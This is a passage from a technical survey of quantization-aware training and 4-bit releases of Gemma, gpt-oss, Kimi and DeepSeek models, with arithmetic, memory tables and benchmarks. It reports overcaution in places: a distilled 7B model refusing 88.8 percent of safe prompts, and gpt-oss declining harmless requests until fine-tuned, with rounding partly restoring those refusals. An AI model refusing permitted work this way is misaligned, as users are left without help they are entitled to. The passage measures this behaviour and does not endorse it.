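Zhang, Zeng and colleagues call the increase in refusals of safe prompts slight, which is hard to reconcile with a rise from 8.4 to 88.8 percent. The repaired 7B student refused almost everything that looked suspicious. The gap between its refusal rates for unsafe and safe prompts shrank from 27 to 9 percentage points, so it became worse at telling them apart. The gap widened for students with at least 8 billion parameters, reaching 62 points for the 32B student, so these models got better at it.

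All 15,000 examples were refusals, so the set had no examples of when not to refuse. STAR-1 had a milder version of the same problem, which Wang and colleagues tried to correct by having GPT-4o rewrite the harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure. They added up to 915 of these with helpful answers. Averaged over two students, the share of safe XSTest prompts that the model did not refuse rose from 68.9 to 78.1 percent, while the safety rate fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

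## April 2025 to June 2026: Gemma models trained for 4-bit use

Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 and added 4-bit versions of all four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, on 18 April. Volunteers were offering conversions made by post-training quantization, but Google used quantization-aware training (QAT), as Meta had for its phone models six months earlier. *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025), a review of quantization methods, presents the release as an example other developers might follow. QAT takes more work than rounding a finished model, so it is worthwhile only if the result beats a good community conversion.

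### Training with rounded weights

During QAT, the training program keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but runs the model with rounded values. For a weight w and a scale s, the rounded value is

r = s × round(w ÷ s)

The program computes the loss L from r, so the loss includes the damage done by rounding. It then has to work out how to change w. For this it needs the gradient, which measures how much the loss changes when the weight changes slightly. By the chain rule, which *Oscillations Make Neural Networks Robust to Quantization* applies to QAT, the gradient is a product:

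dL/dw = dL/dr × dr/dw

The second factor, dr/dw, is zero except at the points halfway between two levels, where r jumps and has no derivative. With a scale of 0.0625, as in the four-weight example, weights of 0.090 and 0.091 both round to 0.0625. Because a small change in w leaves r where it was, the whole product is zero, and ordinary training would never move the weight.

The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which replaces dr/dw with 1:

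dL/dw ≈ dL/dr

The straight-through estimator updates each weight as if the rounding step weren't there, although the loss still comes from the rounded model. The name comes from *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013), which used this shortcut for neurons that switch on and off at random.

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 0.09. The input is 2, the correct output is 0.25, and the loss is the squared error. The weight rounds to 0.0625, so the output is 0.125 and dL/dr is 2 × (0.125 − 0.25) × 2 = −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.005, the first update adds 0.0025 to the weight.

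| | Full-precision weight | Rounded weight | Output | Loss | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0900 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0156 | −0.5 |
| After one update | 0.0925 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.0156 | −0.5 |
| After two updates | 0.0950 | 0.1250 | 0.250 | 0 | 0 |

The first update leaves the rounded weight the same, but the full-precision copy keeps the change, and the second update moves that copy past the halfway point at 0.09375. After training, the developer discards the full-precision copy and publishes the integer 2 with its scale, whereas rounding the original weight directly would have given 1.

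If the correct output were 0.20, the ideal weight would be 0.10, which lies between two levels. The gradient would push the weight up whenever it rounded down, and push it back down whenever it rounded up. *Improving the Straight-Through Estimator with Zeroth-Order Information* (2025) cites earlier findings that such oscillations slow training.

Researchers have proposed many smoother substitutes for dr/dw, but these may not matter much. *Custom Gradient Estimators are Straight-Through Estimators in Disguise* (Schoenbauer, Moro and colleagues, 2024) proved that a large class of them trains almost exactly like the straight-through estimator if the developer adjusts the initial weights and the learning rate. With Adam, a common training algorithm, these adjustments are unnecessary.

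Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, improve the rounding instead. The estimator takes a gradient computed at r and applies it to w, so the further apart the two are, the less reliable the gradient is. Near the end of training, rounding adds roughly

L(r) − L(w) ≈ ½ (r − w)ᵀH(r − w)

to the loss, where H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. GPTQ minimizes a similar quantity, but only once, for a finished model. QUASAR reduces an approximation of it at every training step by trying 15 clipping ranges for each group of weights and fitting the best scale for each. This makes a training step only 1.4 percent slower.

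### Google's recipe for Gemma 3

Yvinec and Culliton (2025) report in *Gemma 3 QAT Models* that Google started each model from its unquantized version and trained it for about 5,000 steps to match that version's probabilities.

Rounding is the only difference between this student and its teacher, so all of the training goes toward undoing the effects of rounding. Meta's recipe, by contrast, repeated supervised fine-tuning, which can also teach the model new things.

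The choice of text still matters because the training can only repair the model's behavior on the kinds of text it includes. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, Google adapted the data to match what the model had seen in pre-training and post-training. Google doesn't give a batch size for these steps, so the amount of text is unknown.

Google's main evidence of quality is that QAT reduced the "perplexity drop" from conversion to Q4_0 by 54 percent. Since lower perplexity is better, this must mean that perplexity rose 54 percent less than it would have without QAT. If ordinary conversion raised it from 10.0 to 10.5, for instance, the QAT version would reach 10.23. Google does not give the perplexities or the size of the model tested, so readers can't tell whether the original loss was large enough to matter.

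Google published no updated benchmark results with the release, as The Decoder's *Gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf sounds like a Wi-Fi password* pointed out. The announcement includes a chart of human preference ratings, but it assumes BF16 for every model.

### Checking the 14.1 GB

Yvinec and Culliton say that loading the weights of the 27B model takes 54 GB of memory in BF16 and 14.1 GB in 4-bit form. The BF16 figure is right, since the model has 27.0 billion parameters, excluding its image encoder. But at 4.5 bits per weight, the 4-bit figure should be 15.2 GB.

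The difference comes from the format, because Q4_0 stores one scale for every block of 32 weights. Google also made a version with one scale per channel, which takes up almost exactly 4 bits per weight. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* lists 14.1 GB for that version and 15.3 GB for the one with blocks of 32.

| Model | BF16 | 4-bit, one scale per channel | 4-bit, one scale per 32 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
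| 1B | 2.0 GB | 0.5 GB | 0.7 GB |
| 4B | 8.0 GB | 2.6 GB | 2.9 GB |
| 12B | 24.0 GB | 6.6 GB | 7.1 GB |
| 27B | 54.0 GB | 14.1 GB | 15.3 GB |

This discrepancy can be hidden by programs that count in gibibytes (GiB) but label them "GB". A gigabyte (GB) is a billion bytes and a gibibyte is about 1.074 billion, so such a program would show 15.2 GB as 14.15, close to Google's 14.1. But Google's BF16 figure of 54 is in ordinary gigabytes, since it would be 50.3 in gibibytes.

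Google recommends the 4-bit 27B model for an NVIDIA RTX 3090, a desktop card with 24 GB of memory, and the 12B model for a laptop card with 8 GB. The weights fit on both cards, but with a context of 32,768 tokens, the 27B model needs 34.0 GB and the 12B model needs 22.0 GB. On the laptop card, the 12B weights in the 32-weight format leave less than 1 GB for everything else.

### The Gemma 4 release of June 2026

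On 5 June 2026, Google released QAT versions of all five Gemma 4 models. There are four kinds of download:

- GGUF files in Q4_0 format, for llama.cpp and similar programs, in all five sizes.
- Unquantized QAT checkpoints in all five sizes, from which others can make more formats.
- 4-bit files for vLLM, a program for serving many users at once, in every size except 26B-A4B, the mixture-of-experts model.
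- Mobile files for the two smallest models, E2B and E4B.

The table combines the memory estimates in Google's documentation with the sizes of Q4_0 files that Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* reports.

| Model | BF16, estimate | Q4_0, estimate | Q4_0, file size | Mobile, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 11.4 GB | 2.9 GB | 3.35 GB | 1.1 GB |
| E4B | 17.9 GB | 4.5 GB | 5.15 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 12B | 26.7 GB | 6.7 GB | 6.98 GB | – |
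| 26B-A4B | 57.7 GB | 14.4 GB | 14.44 GB | – |
| 31B | 69.9 GB | 17.5 GB | 17.65 GB | – |

Google's Q4_0 estimates are a quarter of its BF16 estimates, so they assume 4 bits per weight rather than 4.5. They also include an allowance for overhead, which roughly makes up the difference for the larger models. E2B and E4B are larger than estimated, probably because the standard conversion stores embeddings, of which these models have unusually many, at about 6 bits. *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0*, a page that repackages Google's official file, lists the file's exact size as 14,439,363,584 bytes (14.44 GB or 13.45 GiB).

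Google says QAT gave higher overall quality than standard PTQ but publishes no scores to support this. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not describe the training data or the number of steps either. Google promises "similar quality to bfloat16" in its description of the files, which Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* (2026) quotes.

### How the mobile format gets E2B to about 1 GB

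The mobile format differs from Q4_0 in three main ways. First, its activations are 8-bit numbers with static scales, which Google fixes during training. Meta's quantized Llama models instead compute a new scale for each token, which takes some processing time on the phone. A fixed scale can clip an unusually large activation, but a model trained with the same limit can adapt to it.

Second, each channel of weights has a single scale, which suits the chips in phones and saves almost all of the half bit per weight that Q4_0 uses for scales. But one extreme weight then makes the rounding coarser for the whole channel, rather than only for the 31 other weights that would share its scale in Q4_0.

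Third, some weights have only 2 bits and therefore only four possible values. Google describes these as the parts of the model that "generate tokens" and says it kept the "core reasoning layers" at higher precision. leok7v, in *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)*, gives a more exact breakdown for E2B:

| Precision | Parts of the model |
|---|---|
| 2 bits | Feed-forward blocks of the last 20 layers, output projection, audio encoder |
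| 4 bits | Attention, feed-forward blocks of the first 15 layers, per-layer embeddings |
| 8 bits | Image encoder, the parts that connect the per-layer embeddings to the model |

So the 2-bit part includes the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of a layer's weights, in more than half of the layers. E2B also has 20 layers that reuse the KV cache of earlier ones. If these are the same layers that have 2-bit feed-forward blocks, they do little computation during prompt processing and are used mainly during text generation, which would explain Google's description. E4B is much less compressed. In Unsloth's conversion of its mobile version, only two blocks of weights, both embeddings, are stored at 2 bits per weight, compared with 61 in E2B.

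The 1 GB is the memory the model needs while running, and the file is larger. About half of E2B's parameters are per-layer embeddings, large tables that give each layer extra information about each token. The model looks up only a few entries at a time, so the tables don't all have to be in fast memory. At 4.5 bits each, their 2.34 billion parameters take 1.3 GB. Unsloth's file for the mobile version is 2.19 GB, which leaves about 0.9 GB for the rest of the model, close to Google's estimate of 0.84 GB for a text-only E2B.

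### What outsiders can reproduce

Unsloth found that the standard llama.cpp conversion of the unquantized QAT checkpoints reproduced only about a quarter of the intended bytes. Training has already placed the weights on evenly spaced levels, and a converter that uses a slightly different scale rounds them a second time.

Suppose training has placed a group of weights on multiples of 0.0625, with the largest at 0.4375, or seven steps. A converter that divides the largest magnitude by eight would use a scale of 0.0547. A weight of 0.3125, exactly five steps on the original grid, is 5.71 steps on the new one and rounds to six steps, or 0.328, which reintroduces the rounding error that training had removed.

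Unsloth matched 99.96 percent of the bytes by choosing the scales differently. In its tests on the 26B model, its conversion had the same most likely next token as the QAT checkpoint 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for the standard conversion. For E2B, the figures were 98.2 and 89.3 percent. Unsloth's standard 26B file is the same size as Google's official one, so Google may have converted its file the same way. The percentages measure agreement with the QAT checkpoint, not with the original Gemma 4 or with correct answers.

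Others have converted the checkpoints too. leok7v copied the integers of the mobile E2B model directly into a GGUF file, so only the scales lost some precision. TheStageAI's *gemma-4-E4B-it-qat* contains 2.72 GB and 3.27 GB versions of E4B for Apple devices.

Repeating the training itself is harder, although anyone can download the BF16 model that Google started from, whereas Meta's recipe began from an unpublished checkpoint. Google also publishes code for QAT. The example in Gemma's *Quantization Aware Training (QAT)* trains a 4B model for 500 steps on English-to-French translations. It shows how to run QAT but doesn't reproduce Google's recipe, because it uses the correct translations as targets instead of the unquantized model's probabilities.

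Google still has not published its data mixture or, for Gemma 4, the training settings. A later model, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), which turns text, images and audio into vectors for search, gives some indication of its methods. For this model, Google ran QAT as a separate final stage, with the unquantized model as teacher and starting point. It reports that this took fewer resources than including QAT in fine-tuning and narrowed the quality gap on some tests.

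Counathe and colleagues distilled the BF16 version of E4B into a 4-bit one in five hours, using about 600 million tokens and none of Google's data.

### Official files compared with other 4-bit versions

Counathe and colleagues also ran the most detailed comparison of Google's Gemma 4 files with other versions. For E4B in GGUF format, they measured the KL divergence from the BF16 original, how often both models gave the same next token the highest probability, the average score on ten difficult tests of reasoning, programming and long texts, and the average score on another set of eight tests.

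| E4B version | KL divergence | Same next token | Ten difficult tests | Eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | – | – | 38.1% | 56.9% |
| Plain rounding | 0.194 | 85.7% | 30.6% | 51.6% |
| Google's official QAT file | 0.088 | 90.6% | 35.6% | 54.1% |
| Unsloth's file from Google's QAT weights | 0.071 | 91.8% | – | 55.2% |
| Unsloth's PTQ file | 0.067 | 91.1% | 35.2% | 54.9% |
| QUASAR | 0.044 | 92.8% | 35.6% | 55.9% |

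Google's file clearly beat plain rounding but had no clear advantage over Unsloth's PTQ file, which was made without training. To make this kind of PTQ file, the converter runs sample text through the model to estimate which weights matter most and chooses the scales accordingly. Google's small lead on the difficult tests comes from LongProc, a test of long outputs, where its file scored 57.8 percent and Unsloth's scored 46.2 percent. On the other nine tests, Unsloth's file was slightly ahead on average. Unsloth's conversion of Google's weights scored about one point higher than the official file, a much smaller gain than Unsloth's token comparisons might suggest.

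Results for the 4-bit server files are similar. Counathe and colleagues compared Google's files with their own GPTQ conversions, again using different tests for the two sizes.

| Version | E4B, KL divergence | E4B, eight tests | 12B, KL divergence | 12B, seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 original | – | 56.9% | – | 60.3% |
| Plain rounding | 0.079 | 55.0% | 0.194 | 50.9% |
| GPTQ | 0.031 | 55.0% | 0.041 | 58.2% |
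| Google's official QAT file | 0.064 | 54.4% | 0.044 | 58.4% |
| QUASAR | 0.022 | 56.0% | 0.034 | 58.6% |

GPTQ did about as well as Google's QAT, though it takes far less computation and used slightly fewer bits per weight, with one scale for every 64 weights instead of Google's one for every 32. Google's claim of higher quality than "standard PTQ baselines" holds against plain rounding in most of these tests, but not clearly against GPTQ.

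The strongest result for Google's training comes from the 12B model in GGUF format. A file with Google's QAT weights averaged 59.1 percent on the seven tests, compared with 56.4 percent for a PTQ file with calibrated scales. QUASAR scored 58.7 percent. Counathe and colleagues, who developed QUASAR, had an interest in showing that it beats Google's method but no obvious reason to favor any of the other files.

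Models with similar average scores can still behave differently. In *Gemma 4 QAT Q4_0 vs PTQ Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 Ti*, a user of Google's developer forum compared QAT and PTQ versions of the 12B and 26B models on tasks where the model had to decide, for example, whether to check a fact or decline to answer. Between 68 and 77 percent of the replies differed, and random sampling wasn't the cause because the models always chose the most likely next token. Two replies can differ by a single word, so this doesn't mean that most answers were worse. But the effect on the models' decisions went in opposite directions at the two sizes. The 26B files may come from different revisions of the model, so the 12B comparison is more reliable.

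## August 2025 to 2026: flagships whose main release is 4-bit

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger model has 117 billion parameters and the smaller one 21 billion, and OpenAI released both with most of their weights at 4 bits. OpenAI did not release a 16-bit version, whereas Google had published Gemma 3 at 16 bits before making 4-bit versions from it. NVIDIA's *Fine-Tuning gpt-oss for Accuracy and Performance with Quantization Aware Training* calls the release an industry first. Three Chinese flagships followed: Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, then DeepSeek-V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026.

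In all four cases, the developer describes introducing low precision only in post-training, after the model had learned from trillions of tokens of text. Developers often call such models "natively" 4-bit, which sounds as if they were trained at 4 bits from the start. Training a model at 4 bits throughout is a separate line of research. *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026) simulated it on AMD chips that can't do 4-bit arithmetic, so the experiment could measure accuracy but not speed.

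### MXFP4 and NVFP4

OpenAI chose MXFP4, a floating-point format. Each weight has one bit for its sign, two for an exponent and one for a fraction, which allows the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, positive or negative. INT4 spaces its values evenly, whereas MXFP4 spaces them more closely near zero, where most weights lie.

Each block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale, so a block takes 32 × 4 + 8 = 136 bits, or 4.25 bits per weight. Q4_0 takes 4.5 bits per weight because its scales are 16-bit.

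MXFP4's scale can only be a power of two. The computer can therefore restore a weight just by shifting its exponent, but the scale is often coarser than necessary. NVIDIA's own format, NVFP4, uses the same eight magnitudes with finer scales. According to *QATFactory* (2026), each NVFP4 scale covers only 16 weights, which raises storage to 4.5 bits per weight, and a further scale applies to the whole matrix.

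For the four weights in the earlier rounding example, the smallest MXFP4 scale that keeps them all in range is 0.125, because the next smaller power of two, 0.0625, would turn −0.50 into −8. NVFP4 can use a scale of about 0.083, which places −0.50 exactly at −6.

| Original weight | MXFP4 value | Restored weight | NVFP4 value | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1250 | 1.5 | 0.1250 |
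| −0.50 | −4 | −0.5000 | −6 | −0.5000 |
| 0.33 | 3 | 0.3750 | 4 | 0.3333 |
| 0.07 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.0833 |

The largest error is 0.045 with MXFP4 and 0.013 with NVFP4. In the worst case, a power-of-two scale is almost twice as large as needed.

In *Diagnosing FP4 Inference*, Cim, Kandemir and Topcu (2026) also found MXFP4 the more damaging of the two formats in tests without retraining. They converted one kind of weight matrix at a time in three Qwen2.5 models and measured the perplexity. Two of the three matrices in each feed-forward block were the most sensitive, and the attention matrices were much less so. In mixture-of-experts models, the experts are feed-forward blocks and hold nearly all the weights, so a developer who wants a small file has to quantize the part that plain rounding damages most. This is a good reason to train with the rounding applied.

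### Reproducing the size of gpt-oss

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the feed-forward blocks, which consist almost entirely of experts, are in MXFP4. SemiAnalysis' *gptoss 120b* lists the parts that OpenAI left unquantized: the attention layers, the embeddings, the output layer and the router, which picks the experts for each token.

| Component | Bits per weight | 120b, parameters | 120b, size | 20b, parameters | 20b, size |
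|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward blocks | 4.25 | 114.71 billion | 60.94 GB | 19.12 billion | 10.16 GB |
| Attention | 16 | 0.96 billion | 1.92 GB | 0.64 billion | 1.28 GB |
| Embeddings and output layer | 16 | 1.16 billion | 2.32 GB | 1.16 billion | 2.32 GB |
| Total | – | 116.83 billion | 65.18 GB | 20.91 billion | 13.76 GB |

In gibibytes, the unit OpenAI uses for its files, the totals are 60.7 and 12.8, compared with 60.8 and 12.8 on the model card. The 0.1 difference may come from the routers, which the calculation counts at 4.25 bits per parameter although they use 16.

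With all their weights at 16 bits, the models would take up 234 and 42 GB. The larger one would need at least three 80 GB GPUs, whereas the released version fits on one and leaves about 15 GB for the cache. OpenAI says the released version of the smaller model runs in 16 GB, which leaves only about 2 GB for everything besides the weights.

Quantizing the attention layers of gpt-oss-120b as well would have saved only 1.4 GB. Mixture-of-experts models suit selective quantization because the experts contain most of the parameters, 98 percent in gpt-oss-120b and 91 percent in gpt-oss-20b.

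In OpenAI's tests, the 13.76 GB gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5 percent on GPQA Diamond and 91.7 percent on AIME 2025 at its highest reasoning setting, without tools. DeepSeek-R1, which takes up 671 GB, had the same GPQA Diamond score in January and scored 70.0 percent on AIME 2025. To reach its AIME score, gpt-oss-20b used an average of more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem. At its lowest setting, it scored 37.1 percent on AIME 2025.

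### Kimi K2 Thinking and the cost of errors in long reasoning

Kimi K2 Thinking is a reasoning model with about a trillion parameters. Moonshot AI designed it for long tasks in which it searches the web or runs programs between steps, making up to 200 or 300 tool calls in a row. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking* reports that quantization-aware training (QAT) during post-training brought the expert weights to INT4 and roughly doubled text generation speed.

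Kimi K2 Thinking's files take up 594 GB, compared with 1 TB for the earlier Kimi K2 Instruct, according to *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques*. One terabyte for a trillion parameters is about 8 bits per weight. Moving to 4 bits therefore roughly halved the data the GPU reads for each token, so the doubled speed is to be expected.

Moonshot explains that it used QAT because reasoning models write such long texts that quantization often makes them substantially worse. A simple calculation shows how length can matter. Suppose rounding causes one serious slip per 100,000 tokens on average. The chance of at least one slip in n tokens is then

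1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ

This is 0.5 percent for an ordinary reply of 500 tokens and 62 percent for 96,000 tokens, the most that Moonshot allowed for reasoning in several of its mathematics and science tests. The real effect is smaller, since reasoning models often correct their mistakes. Even so, a flaw too rare to show up in short answers can spoil many long ones, and perplexity would hardly change because it averages over all tokens.

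Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K2 Thinking*, calls the savings in memory and time "lossless", but Moonshot reports all its benchmark results at INT4, with no 16-bit scores for comparison. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) provides some support. It describes how several teams rebuilt the method with public software. (The title overstates the saving, since 594 GB of weights need at least five H200 GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, and the article later describes a single machine.) The teams used reinforcement learning to train Kimi K2 Thinking and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. With the text generated at INT4, AIME 2024 scores rose about as fast and as far as with 8-bit or 16-bit generation. These results cover only mathematics, though it does involve long reasoning.

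The choice of INT4 over a 4-bit float had to do with hardware. LMSYS notes that software for INT4 weights was mature on the GPUs most people had in early 2026. Those GPUs convert the weights back to 16 bits before calculating, so the gain comes entirely from storing and reading less data.

### DeepSeek-V4: from FP32 to FP4 to FP8

DeepSeek applied MXFP4 to the expert weights of V4 during post-training, along with part of the mechanism that selects which earlier tokens the model should pay attention to. *DeepSeek-V4* describes how each training step handles the experts:

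1. The training program keeps a master copy of every weight in FP32, a 32-bit float.
2. It rounds the master copy to MXFP4.
3. It converts the rounded weights to FP8 and runs the model with those.
4. It computes the gradients for the FP8 weights and applies them directly to the FP32 copy, as the straight-through estimator does.

All the rounding happens in step 2. Step 3 is lossless even though the two formats organize their scales differently. MXFP4 has one scale for each block of 32 weights, while DeepSeek's FP8 format has one for each 128-by-128 square of weights, which contains 512 of these blocks. Each FP8 weight has two more exponent bits than an FP4 weight, and these can encode the difference between a block's scale and the square's.

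Suppose the square has a scale of 1/16 and one of its blocks has a scale of 1/64. A weight that MXFP4 stores as 3 in that block has the value 3/64. FP8 stores it as 0.75, because 0.75 × 1/16 = 3/64, and FP8 can represent 0.75 exactly. This works as long as the scales within a square differ by no more than a factor of about 16,000, a limit set by the ranges of the two formats. DeepSeek checked that its weights meet this condition.

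Converting FP4 to FP8 let DeepSeek reuse its existing training software without changes. It also sacrificed little speed, since current chips multiply FP4 by FP8 no faster than FP8 by FP8. For now, the benefit of FP4 is that it saves memory, though DeepSeek expects future hardware could multiply FP4 by FP8 about a third more efficiently.

When V4 generates text during reinforcement learning, DeepSeek uses the actual FP4 weights instead of simulating them, so the model behaves as it will for users. The smaller weights also speed up this stage. DeepSeek quantized the teachers for V4's on-policy distillation in the same way, so the probabilities V4 learned to match also came from models adapted to 4 bits.

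### Kimi K3 moves to MXFP4

Moonshot switched from INT4 to MXFP4 weights for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the company applied QAT from supervised fine-tuning onward, with MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations (8-bit floats that also share scales), "for broad hardware compatibility". One likely reason for the switch is that NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips support 4-bit floats but have no instructions for INT4 arithmetic. *INT4 vs FP4* points out this limitation in a discussion of Kimi's earlier INT4 release.

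Moonshot published the K3 weights on 27 July 2026. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 TB, which is close to an estimate from the parameter counts. K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, of which about 49 billion are in MXFP4, according to Feng and Bertoncini (2026), in *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*. The other 55 billion are in BF16. If the model has no other BF16 parameters, these take 110 GB and the remaining 2,745 billion parameters take 1,458 GB at 4.25 bits each, for a total of 1.57 TB.

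Most of K3's parameters are stored in 4 bits, but more than half of those used for any given token have 16 bits. Feng and Bertoncini contrast it with GLM 5.2, another large open-weight model, whose low-precision version stores about 97 percent of its active parameters at low precision. Two "4-bit" models of similar size can therefore differ considerably in how much rounding affects each token.

### No 16-bit original to lose anything from

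With Gemma 3, a tester could check whether the 4-bit version still refused what the 16-bit one refused. gpt-oss has no official 16-bit version to compare. OpenAI says it ran all its evaluations with the same MXFP4 quantization as in the published files, so any refusal rate it reports applies to the model people download. Moonshot says it likewise ran its K2 Thinking benchmarks in the INT4 format it published.

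Using 4-bit weights may still have made the model less capable or less reliable in refusing than if OpenAI had post-trained it at 16 bits. Outsiders can't check this, because they would have to repeat the post-training.

Some users still want a 16-bit version. In *BF16 when?*, a thread on K3's Hugging Face page, one asks for it and others reply that none exists. Anyone can make 16-bit files by multiplying each stored value by its scale, but these contain the same numbers, so they take almost four times the space with no gain in quality. For gpt-oss-120b, they would take 234 GB instead of 65 GB.

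The developer's own master copy holds the weights as they were before rounding, but LMSYS's experiment suggests that it isn't the true parent, because nobody trained the model to run with unrounded weights. The teams trained a model with simulated INT4 rounding but let it generate text with the unrounded BF16 weights. They then compared the probabilities that the training and generating programs gave to the same tokens. The probabilities differed much more than when both programs used INT4, because the model had learned to compensate for the rounding, and this compensation caused errors when the rounding was absent. The experiment measured consistency, not the quality of the answers.

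### Fine-tuning in 16 bits reopens the gap

A 4-bit release is inconvenient for the many companies that adapt open-weight models. Fine-tuning makes many tiny changes to the weights, which are too small to represent with only eight magnitudes. NVIDIA therefore recommends converting gpt-oss to 16 bits before fine-tuning. The resulting 16-bit model then has to be quantized again, which can degrade it.

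In LMSYS's *Fine-tune and deploy gpt-oss MXFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA team measured that damage for gpt-oss-20b. The team fine-tuned the model to reason in languages other than English and to stop refusing harmless requests that look suspicious, such as one for five ways to make fire, which the original model had declined. The figures are the share of test prompts on which the model did what it should.

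| Version of gpt-oss-20b | Reasoning in other languages | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original, MXFP4 | 16% | 30% |
| Fine-tuned, BF16 | 99% | 98% |
| Fine-tuned, then rounded to MXFP4 | 89% | 59% |
| Fine-tuned, then QAT for MXFP4 | 100% | 97% |

Rounding lowered the score by 10 points on the first task but by 39 on the second, undoing more than half of the change fine-tuning had made to the model's refusals.

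This is probably because the original weights all lie exactly on MXFP4's grid. If fine-tuning raises a weight from 0.125 to 0.14 and the next value on the grid is 0.1875, rounding returns the weight to 0.125. A change survives only if it moves the weight more than halfway to the next value. Rounding would therefore move the model back toward its original behavior, which is consistent with both scores falling toward those of the original.

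In this experiment, the model slipped back toward refusing too much. A company that had fine-tuned gpt-oss to refuse more kinds of requests could lose part of that training the same way, and tests of the 16-bit version wouldn't reveal the loss.

QAT repaired the damage on both tasks. The recipe in NVIDIA's own article starts with ordinary fine-tuning at 16 bits, then trains the model again with simulated rounding and a low learning rate. Skipping the first stage gave worse results. NVIDIA also reports that its NVFP4 format gave a 2 to 3 percent lower loss on held-out examples than MXFP4. NVIDIA has an interest in this result because it sells the chips designed for NVFP4, but the format's finer scales make the improvement plausible. Both articles cover the same two tasks, and neither reports what happened to the model's refusals of harmful requests.

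Reinforcement learning on K3 seems to cause less trouble. Feng and Bertoncini of Applied Compute trained it at 16 bits while an MXFP4 copy generated the text. The two copies' probabilities differed about as much as when both ran at 16 bits. They suspect this is because so many of K3's active parameters stay at 16 bits. A model like GLM 5.2 might do worse. LMSYS found that errors grew when it generated text at INT4 without simulating the rounding in training.

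Another way around the problem is to leave the 4-bit weights unchanged. LMSYS (2026) added small LoRA matrices to K3's MXFP4 checkpoint and trained them by reinforcement learning, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 43.3 to 76.7 percent in 12 hours. A model of K3's class should score far higher than 43.3 percent before this training, so the setup probably held it back, for instance by limiting the length of its replies. The test shows that the training works, but provides little evidence of what it adds to K3's abilities.

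### Converting Kimi models to NVFP4

A 4-bit model may also need conversion to a different 4-bit format. For example, NVIDIA has published NVFP4 versions of two Kimi models for its Blackwell chips. These count as community conversions because Moonshot made the original models.

The first, from February 2026, is a conversion of Kimi K2.5, which succeeded K2 Thinking and has INT4 weights. NVIDIA (2026) converted the weights to BF16, then quantized weights and activations to NVFP4, using CNN and Daily Mail news articles as sample text. Some loss is unavoidable because the two 4-bit formats represent different sets of values. INT4 can store 5 and 7, while a 4-bit float with the same scale has to replace them with 4 or 6, and changing the scale only moves the error to other values.

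Kimi K3 is easier to convert from MXFP4 to NVFP4 because both formats use the same magnitudes and NVFP4's scales can represent powers of two. A converter can split each block of 32 weights into two blocks of 16 and give both the old scale. This leaves every expert weight unchanged as long as the scales in a matrix don't differ too widely. NVIDIA (2026) released its conversion in August and needed no sample text to make it, but did reduce the precision of the attention weights from BF16 to FP8.

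| Model and test | Original | NVFP4 version |
|---|---|---|
| K2.5, knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| K2.5, programming (LiveCodeBench) | 84.7% | 84.0% |
| K2.5, scientific programming (SciCode) | 47.7% | 48.7% |
| K2.5, mathematics (AIME 2025) | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| K3, science (GPQA Diamond) | 93.2% | 92.8% |
| K3, scientific programming (SciCode) | 58.4% | 58.6% |
| K3, customer service with tools (Tau2-bench) | 80.6% | 79.8% |
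| K3, images and text (MMMU-Pro) | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| K3, long documents (AA-LCR) | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| K3, work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 80.3% | 80.2% |

All the figures come from NVIDIA's own runs, and by these tests neither conversion did measurable harm. Across K2.5 and K3, the largest drop was 0.8 points, and five of the ten scores rose slightly after conversion, one of them by only 0.1 points. For comparison, NVIDIA's SciCode score for the unconverted K2.5 was one point below Moonshot's published score.

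The K3 conversion doesn't save memory either. The download is about 1.6 TB, slightly larger than the original, because NVFP4 needs an extra quarter of a bit per weight. The conversion is meant for hardware built to run NVFP4.

Owners of ordinary computers face a similar question with GGUF. In ChuckMcSneed's discussion *Q4_0=INT4?*, users consider whether Kimi K2 Thinking can be converted to Q4_0 without loss, since its INT4 format and Q4_0 both use blocks of 32 integers with a 16-bit scale. The answer depends on how the converter chooses the scales. LMSYS's version of the training method uses the integers from −7 to 7. If Moonshot's does too, a converter that sets the scale by dividing the largest weight by eight will round the weights a second time, the same mistake that Unsloth found in the standard conversion of Gemma 4.

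NVIDIA reports no refusal rates for either of its Kimi conversions. Readers can't infer them from the steady benchmark scores, as Kadadekar's tests of other quantized models showed.

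## 2024 to November 2026: safety tests of quantized models

Models quantized to 8 bits mostly refuse the same requests as their 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, the results range from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals, depending on the model and the conversion method. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers quantized themselves, usually ones with at most 8 billion parameters, so it applies more directly to community conversions than to official variants.

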